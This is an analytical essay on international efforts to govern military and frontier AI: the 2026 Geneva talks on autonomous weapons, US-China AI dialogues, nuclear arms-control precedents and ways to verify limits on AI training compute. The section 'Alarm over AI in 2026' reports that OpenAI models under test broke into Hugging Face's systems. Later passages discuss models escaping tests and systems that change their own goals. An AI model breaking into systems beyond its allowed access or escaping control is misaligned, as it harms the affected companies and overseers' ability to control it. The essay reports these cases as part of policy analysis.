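Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning those with unpredictable effects and those designed or used to attack human beings directly. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits, for example on what they may attack, for how long and over what area. These rules could allow a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, but would ban a drone that searches a town for people who look like soldiers.

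Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. That law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before attacking. A commander who releases a drone that can't tell a farmer from a soldier is therefore probably already breaking the law. The United States has also long argued that automation can make attacks more accurate, which is plausible for some weapons.

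This view is weak because governments disagree about what existing law requires of people who use these weapons. During earlier talks, the United States said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a legal requirement, and Russia found it too subjective, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they thought the law already required human control, they would lose little by writing it down. The Holy See makes a different objection, that an army could obey every existing rule and still be wrong to let a machine decide to kill.

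The experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The last session was mostly about wording. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), by a South Korean campaigner who attended, describes a dispute over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Egypt warned that if "control" came first, an army might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted "judgment" first. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea wanted "control" first, and the report used their order. Ireland and Norway secured an added sentence requiring people to judge which measures the law requires and carry them out, however an army exercises control.

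American and Russian lawyers also removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person approve targets found by algorithms before an attack, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, citing *The Washington Post*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the final report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. The two governments used to resist this idea but accepted it in the report, which is not binding.

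### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty and wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

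Russia stopped the conference on its first morning. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, so the conference couldn't adopt an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia had raised the same objection in 2023, forcing the convention's annual meeting to proceed informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

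Because the convention decides by consensus, the majority had to keep rewriting its proposal until nobody objected. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the conference president confirmed that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate".

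| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

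The conference accepted the last version shortly before 5 a.m. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. But the Geneva mandate refers only to "an instrument", not a convention, and this vaguer noun weakens it more than the word "elaborate" does.

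Like Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, although diplomats told *The Guardian* that American delegates tried to find a compromise while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks. Antena 3, relaying that report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had joined 42 other states in a United Nations working paper (2025) that supported moving to negotiations, which is compatible with that preference because a government can negotiate without wanting a treaty. Still, Germany's chancellor and Türkiye's foreign minister had signed Stubb and Støre's call two months earlier, so their signatures on a general appeal did not reliably indicate how their diplomats would treat a specific text.

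Putin's support at Valdai for human control and rules on AI was also a poor guide to Russia's position in the talks on autonomous weapons. Seven weeks later, the head of his delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given them no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" in a text whose legal form was still undecided. That objection is hard to reconcile with wanting rules, even though Russia can say that it supports the principle and opposes only a new treaty.

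### What 163 votes could not do

In October the General Assembly's disarmament committee, to which every UN member belongs, had voted 163 to 5 in favor of negotiations, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. The resolution could not give the Geneva conference a mandate, because Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations and the convention's parties decide what they will negotiate. Four of the five opponents belong to the convention, and any of them could block a decision there.

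The vote also left open what kind of agreement states wanted. Anews quotes the ICRC describing the vote as a call "to negotiate an instrument", and an instrument can be a treaty or a political text.

Support in the committee has barely changed over four years, even though the resolution's wording has become stronger. It got 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes the 2025 text as asking the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", whereas the 2026 text called for the negotiations themselves. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in the following two years.

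China's position is less clear. It abstained in October but was among the states open to a protocol in Geneva. Since 2018 it has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Part of its definition is that nobody can switch the weapon off once it starts, and few armies would want such a weapon. A treaty that used that definition could get China to join but leave most of the weapons people worry about legal.

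### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. She also acknowledged that Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026, and that some would view the outcome pessimistically, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Because of the procedural dispute, the parties also never reviewed how they were carrying out the convention's existing rules, at a time of several major wars.

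The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a 14th year "while these weapons enable atrocities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nobody knows how many attacks by fully autonomous weapons have taken place. Drones caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but the UN report that gives this figure counts semi-autonomous drones along with others, according to Mother Jones.

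Nakamitsu has a point about the mandate. The experts' previous task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they are to produce the instrument. That is a small step forward for three years of work. The campaigners judge its value more accurately, because Russia and the United States will have the same veto in 2028 and the mandate gives them no reason to use it differently. A change of government in Washington or an end to the war in Ukraine might give them one.

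Making the text non-binding would not guarantee agreement either. In February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign voluntary principles on military AI at a summit in Spain. Only 35 of the more than 80 participating countries signed, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which cites Reuters. Officials there described a fear of falling behind less restrained rivals.

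### Biden, Xi and the decision to use nuclear weapons

The United States and China have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Chinese government summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

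The statement is not legally binding and provides no way to check compliance. Neither president had to give anything up, since no leader has an obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war. But it was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything about AI and nuclear weapons together, and China had long resisted talks about its nuclear weapons.

The sentence covers only the final decision. A president could keep that decision and still depend on an AI system to report whether missiles were coming. In Putin's story, Petrov caught the error at that stage. The United States, Britain and France had promised more broadly in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. Russia isn't known to have made a comparable formal commitment, although Putin has endorsed the principle in speeches.

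These promises did not lead to matching votes at the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It went further than the Lima statement because it covered whole systems and not only the decision to use the weapons, but the vote still suggests that nuclear powers would rather describe their own policy than let other countries define it.

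Donald Trump has not clearly renewed Biden's statement. His September 2026 summit with Xi produced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but reports of the summit mention no nuclear pledge. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

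This understanding would cover a nuclear launch and much else, but it is vaguer than the one from Lima. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "no major military operation". The first version would rule out autonomous weapons, while the second might allow thousands of small drone attacks if a general had ordered the campaign. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says only that the countries should keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. American delegates in Geneva mentioned the presidents' talks but still would not accept a binding treaty.

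### The way out, and what it costs

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the convention without waiting for Russia. In 1996 the convention's parties failed to ban anti-personnel mines and only tightened the rules on using them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated it outside the convention, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Norway started a similar process after the convention's talks on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, stalled in 2006, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

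Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could follow either example or use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They may also be able to stay within the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that, under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, with all states invited. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 had said by September that they were ready to negotiate. Supporters would probably still have to fight over whether the conference could make decisions by vote.

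The threat to leave has become somewhat less credible. After the previous review conference failed in 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots compared the situation to the one that led to the earlier bans and hoped for treaty negotiations in 2022. Five years later, the same states were back in the same forum. Some may have stayed because they thought a treaty without the main military powers would achieve too little.

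The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and all three would probably stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons. Shaming them would also be harder, because a mine is easy to recognize, while a software update can make a human-controlled drone autonomous without changing how it looks. A treaty without them could still stop its members from buying, selling or hosting such weapons, and it would give courts and journalists a definition of a violation.

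Members might later leave, though. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they had come to fear Russia, which had never joined it. The leaders of three of these countries, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

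## Does a shared sense of danger produce agreements?

The five states that decided to leave the landmine treaty did so because they felt threatened, whereas Putin expects a sense of threat to bring states to an agreement. A testable version of his theory is that, after a frightening event, the main rivals accept limits on themselves that they had refused before. Talks alone wouldn't confirm this, since rivals also talk in calm years. The test also needs a way to judge how frightened leaders were without looking at what they signed. Otherwise, a supporter of the theory could explain every failure to agree by saying that leaders weren't scared enough yet.

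### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 created a widely shared sense of danger. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Under his plan, an international authority with inspectors would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. No state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

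Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union that states should ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls, and he insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to inspection while only the Americans had the bomb. The Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's proposal without any way to check that nobody else was building one. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

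The American and Soviet governments mostly feared each other. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how Stalin set up a crash programme to build an atomic bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. Soviet scientists exploded their first bomb in August 1949. In this case, fear sped up the arms race and produced no limits.

### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits Putin's theory much better. The United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it and the Soviet Union came close to war. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

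The hotline between Washington and Moscow placed no limits on either country, but the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests did, and it meets even a strict standard for an agreement produced by a shared sense of danger. The Americans and British had offered a similar treaty in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow had rejected it. In July 1963 Moscow accepted the idea, and the negotiators finished in less than two weeks.

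The treaty also had causes that predated the crisis. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's teeth. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), a history of the disarmament movement, Lawrence Wittner gives public protest much of the credit for the treaty. The protest was also a response to danger, but it had been building for nine years, and the danger came from tests that governments were conducting deliberately.

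Detection also mattered. Other countries could pick up the debris from an atmospheric test, but an underground test might be mistaken for an earthquake. The negotiators had originally wanted to ban all tests, which would have required inspections. After the crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, and the Americans came down to seven. Although the two governments had just risked nuclear war, they could not agree on a number, so they left underground tests out of the ban.

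The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was easy for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep because it allowed underground tests. Both countries moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Khrushchev also wanted relief from the cost of the arms race, and both sides hoped to restrain other states, though France and China refused to sign. President Kennedy told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that the treaty was part of a wider settlement that kept West Germany from having nuclear weapons.

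The Cuban missile crisis probably explains why Moscow agreed in 1963, but these other motives better explain the terms it accepted. The crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to arm faster, because they had backed down from a position of weakness. They had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. Some of that build-up would have happened anyway, but fear does not seem to have stopped the superpowers from arming in the 1960s.

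### Limits for other countries

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 owes less to the Cuban missile crisis. Ireland had proposed the idea in 1958, and the General Assembly had endorsed it without opposition in 1961. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and China tested its first bomb the next year. The United States and the Soviet Union could work together once the Americans had dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share in the weapons. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin describes keeping both friends and enemies from getting the bomb as a central aim of American foreign policy.

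The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly limited countries other than the two superpowers. It obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate about their own weapons, but the Soviet stockpile grew roughly fourfold between 1968 and 1986. The two countries first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. No new scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis preceded that agreement.

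McNamara points out that the non-proliferation treaty has endured while many treaties between Washington and Moscow have not. It is probably no accident that the treaty that has lasted asks least of the strongest states. The record of the others is poor:

| Treaty | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
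| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | Tanks, artillery and aircraft | Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear explosions | It never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
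| New START (2010) | Long-range warheads and their launchers | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty's term ended in February 2026 |

The weapons are still there, so if danger alone held such agreements together, these treaties should have survived.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The three set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

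Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the pledge as a recycled vow, since Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made it in 1985. That is a little too dismissive, because two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. But five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the pledge in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, so states can make the pledge and still pursue almost any policy. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI, although one of the three men behind it had predicted that fear of AI would bring states together.

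### Alarm over AI in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was much closer to loss of control than the criminal cyberattacks that worried Burnham and Putin that autumn. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed OpenAI's management rather than "a bunch of agents", and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He had a point about responsibility, but if the problem is one company's managers, the obvious remedy is to hold them accountable domestically, which doesn't require a treaty.

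On 23 September, two days after Stubb and Støre published their call, the UN Security Council heard from the heads of the two companies involved, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity if people managed it badly. He asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

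ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports the American, Chinese and British responses. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force countries to take sides, and recommended open-source models. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied that the company heads were right and that governments could not leave the problem to them.

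France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who had called the meeting, said countries must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then". The comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because the first attempt to regulate the atom, the Baruch Plan, failed. In one way the position in 2026 was worse, because the leading power rejected international control of its technology. The leading power in 1946 had at least offered to accept such control, on terms that suited it.

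At their summit in Washington the same week, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times. Neither accepted any limit on developing or using AI. Trump told reporters afterwards that "they" wanted to stop American progress, CBS News reports. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research group in Beijing, thought the working-level contacts could do more to steady relations than the leaders' personal diplomacy, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

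The first round of the dialogue took place shortly before the summit, as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gave the dialogue senior leaders, Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, and a regular place to meet. It also meant that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would have moved the talks from exchanging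 views towards agreeing on duties. It isn't clear whether the November round took place, and neither government is known to have published a result by early December.

Competition continued in the meantime. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

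So far, the events of 2026 count against the theory. The question is still open, because the test ban came more than nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the same interval after the Hugging Face break-in would end in April 2027. But the governments did not ask for more time. Washington said it opposed global limits on principle, and another month of talks would not change that.

### An incident channel and the 1963 hotline

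People had suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow before the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis showed why the two governments needed one, as an important letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The hotline, which used teleprinters rather than telephones, was working by the end of August 1963. The agreement that set it up specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a back-up radio link through Tangier, and the equipment each side would supply. It also required both governments to deliver messages promptly to their leaders.

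In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the Moscow–Washington hotline to tell Soviet leaders that he was sending planes to help the crew. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the Arab–Israeli war. The hotline could help prevent such misunderstandings even though it didn't limit either country's weapons.

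The AI channel had no comparable public plan. In November Bessent was still saying that the two countries "are establishing" it, and neither had explained who would answer, what counts as an incident or how quickly a government must report one. It would also be harder to use. Johnson knew where his planes were going and wanted Moscow to know too, but a government may learn about an AI incident late, from a company that would rather keep the facts private. Warning Beijing that an American model had escaped from a test could reveal what the model can do and how badly its owner guarded it, so Washington would have to weigh the danger to China against its own embarrassment.

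A channel is also useless if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and crisis prevention. Officials met on 2 and 3 November to discuss the subject, but progress on the memorandum was slow and American officials held differing views, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The hotline's history supports their argument, since by 1967 its operators had been exchanging test messages for nearly four years.

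The convention that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident may be a closer model. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation in April 1986. That September, states adopted a binding agreement to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and it entered into force in October. The agreement dealt with the secrecy that had made the accident worse, but it did not close any reactors. Alarm can evidently lead states to agree very quickly to a legal duty to report when that duty does not restrict their industries.

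### What leaders were afraid of

Leaders who all say they fear a technology may fear different things. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared that a misunderstanding could start a war neither wanted. Each would have been in danger even if his own country had been ahead in nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, Stalin feared that the United States would have the bomb and he would not. Building his own bomb was the natural response, and a treaty that froze the American lead would have made his fear worse.

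Much of the fear in Washington and Beijing is still, like Stalin's, fear of a rival. Bessent fears Chinese models, and Chinese officials fear American "digital hegemony". Loss of control is more like an accidental nuclear war, because an escaped system could harm the country that built it. In principle, that should make agreement easier than it was for missiles. But a government can take this risk seriously and still think its own laboratories are more careful than its rivals', in which case it will want them to finish first.

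Even the right kind of shared fear isn't enough to produce an agreement. Countries gave up little by signing the test ban, outsiders could see whether they were complying, and the ban put pressure on countries that had not yet caught up. A limit on training frontier models would give the United States at most the last of these advantages. When a limit would require a large sacrifice, alarmed governments tend to choose domestic measures or better communications. The birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, for instance, led to a Chinese criminal law and international guidelines but no new treaty.

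The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. Nuclear weapons have one main purpose, while McNamara stresses that AI runs through the whole of society. The private companies that build AI may also lose their market if they wait. Although everyone agreed about what a nuclear bomb does, AI experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. A government that doesn't want limits can therefore find a respectable scientist who says they are unnecessary.

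### Waiting for a warning

Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council in Washington, expects fatal mistakes by military AI to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he told VOA that people should work out how such errors could start or widen a war "before paying a terrible price". He accepts something like Putin's prediction and treats it as a reason to prepare early.

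Waiting for warnings to prompt an agreement is reasonable only if the warnings are survivable. Suppose that one in ten serious AI failures would be irreparable, and that governments will accept limits only after three serious failures. The chance that at least one of the three is irreparable is then about 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the true share of irreparable failures could be far lower. But leaders who have come through several small failures may conclude that the next will be small. Nobody can count on the luck of the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into a treaty without any nuclear weapon being used.

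Early rules can still target the wrong thing. If the UN had adopted a total cloning ban in 2003, it would have outlawed a research method that many laboratories abandoned a few years later for a better one. A 2023 rule based only on training compute would have missed some of the later progress from letting finished models run longer on each question. A bad treaty is also harder to fix than a bad national law because its members usually have to agree on the amendment.

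Several Chinese advisers made this case at a forum in Hong Kong, after Amodei and Altman published essays on 30 November urging more caution in AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that restrictions should apply to systems that can exceed their designed limits or change their own goals, not to AI development in general. His target is sensible, but developers may not discover that a system can do these things until they have trained it. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports and still innovates. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that these advisers did not dismiss the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that recursive self-improvement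 had already begun.

The aviation industry learned much of what it knows about safety from crashes. It could do so because everyone outside the crash survived to study the wreckage, which may not be true of an accident involving the most capable AI. Gong's compulsory incident reports are less open to this objection, since governments can require them before they agree on how dangerous AI is or which systems to restrict. Stubb and Støre's signers also want countries to share reports of serious incidents, and the United States and China have already agreed to build a communication channel that could be used for this.

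## Can anyone check that an agreement is kept?

Gong's compulsory incident reports would be useful, but the people who write them may have something to hide. A government that is secretly breaking a treaty won't report itself, so other governments need their own way to detect violations. How good their checks must be depends on what a government could gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

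### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state that breaks an agreement gains g if nobody notices and loses L if the others catch it, which happens with probability p. Its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)g − pL. Complying is at least as good when this is zero or less, that is, when p is at least g/(g + L).

If a state would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose only 1 by getting caught, it complies only when the chance of detection is at least 80 per cent. If the loss rises to 4, a 50 per cent chance is enough. In theory, governments can therefore make up for weak inspections with harsher penalties. But a penalty deters a state only if it expects other countries to impose it, and they may prefer to keep trading with a large country that cheats.

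Inspectors also get more than one chance to find a secret programme. If they have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any year, it goes undetected for three years with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so they find it about 66 per cent of the time. When g and L are both 4, that is enough to deter a three-year programme but not one that finishes in a year. Large AI training runs are therefore harder to deter, because they take only months.

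The calculation treats the chance of detection each year as independent, but a programme hidden well enough to survive its first year will probably be hard to find in its second. The model also assumes that late discovery cancels the gain, but a state that already has a bomb or superior AI can usually keep it. If a government thinks a lead in AI would be permanent, g may be so large that no realistic inspection deters it. If g is 99 times L, for example, the chance of detection must reach 99 per cent. The model also leaves out honest states, which may abandon a treaty because they can't tell whether the others are keeping it.

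### What there is to count

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends monitoring this hardware because chips are physical objects that people can count and withhold, while code and data are easy to copy. Examining the model itself would be more direct, but researchers don't yet understand these systems well enough to prove much about them to a distrustful foreign government.

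New chips are the easiest to track. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, so inspectors at a few factories could record most of these chips before they were shipped.

Chips already in use are harder to track. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Epoch AI bases its figure on company accounts and analysts' estimates, and its *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its ranges span a factor of about two. The estimates are good enough to compare companies or countries, but they would not reveal that a few thousand chips had gone missing.

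Many more chips than that have already gone missing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, while the United States was trying to stop them.

A large data centre is hard to hide, even from outsiders with no right to enter it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services could probably find a site with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about a site with the capacity of 1,000, and expect finding one to become quite difficult below 100.

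Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by counting them, so they would have to combine several methods. For example, a company that wants to train a model in a declared data centre would first report the planned run, and the data centre's owner would check the report before letting the company use the chips. Visiting inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with a register and install cameras and power meters. If the declared work should use 60 per cent of the site's electricity but the meters show 90 per cent, the inspectors would ask for an explanation.

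The chips, or devices attached to the cables between them, also record the work. Inspectors repeat a small, randomly chosen part of the run on a separate computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the company probably did what it reported. These checks would not uncover a second, undeclared data centre. To find one, inspectors would need the factory register, customs records, intelligence and perhaps an employee willing to talk.

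### How many chips a hidden run needs

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's law on frontier AI applies, would need about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. An H100 can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but about 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic in a long run, so each chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. At the world average power use for an H100-equivalent, the chips would draw roughly 20 megawatts, and intelligence services would probably notice.

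If better methods cut the necessary computing eightfold, about 3,600 chips would be enough, drawing some 2.5 megawatts. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone would find a site of about that size. Newer chips would make it smaller still. According to Epoch AI, the roughly 800,000 Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s each. The original run would take about 11,600 of these chips, and the more efficient one about 1,450. A treaty should therefore limit total computing capacity, because a limit on the number of chips would loosen as chips improve.

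It is uncertain how soon the computing needed to reach a given level of ability will fall eightfold. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between two- and 50-fold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate than tenfold.

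| Source | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until 3,600 chips can do the work of 29,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 23 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 14 months to 3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 11 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 6 months |

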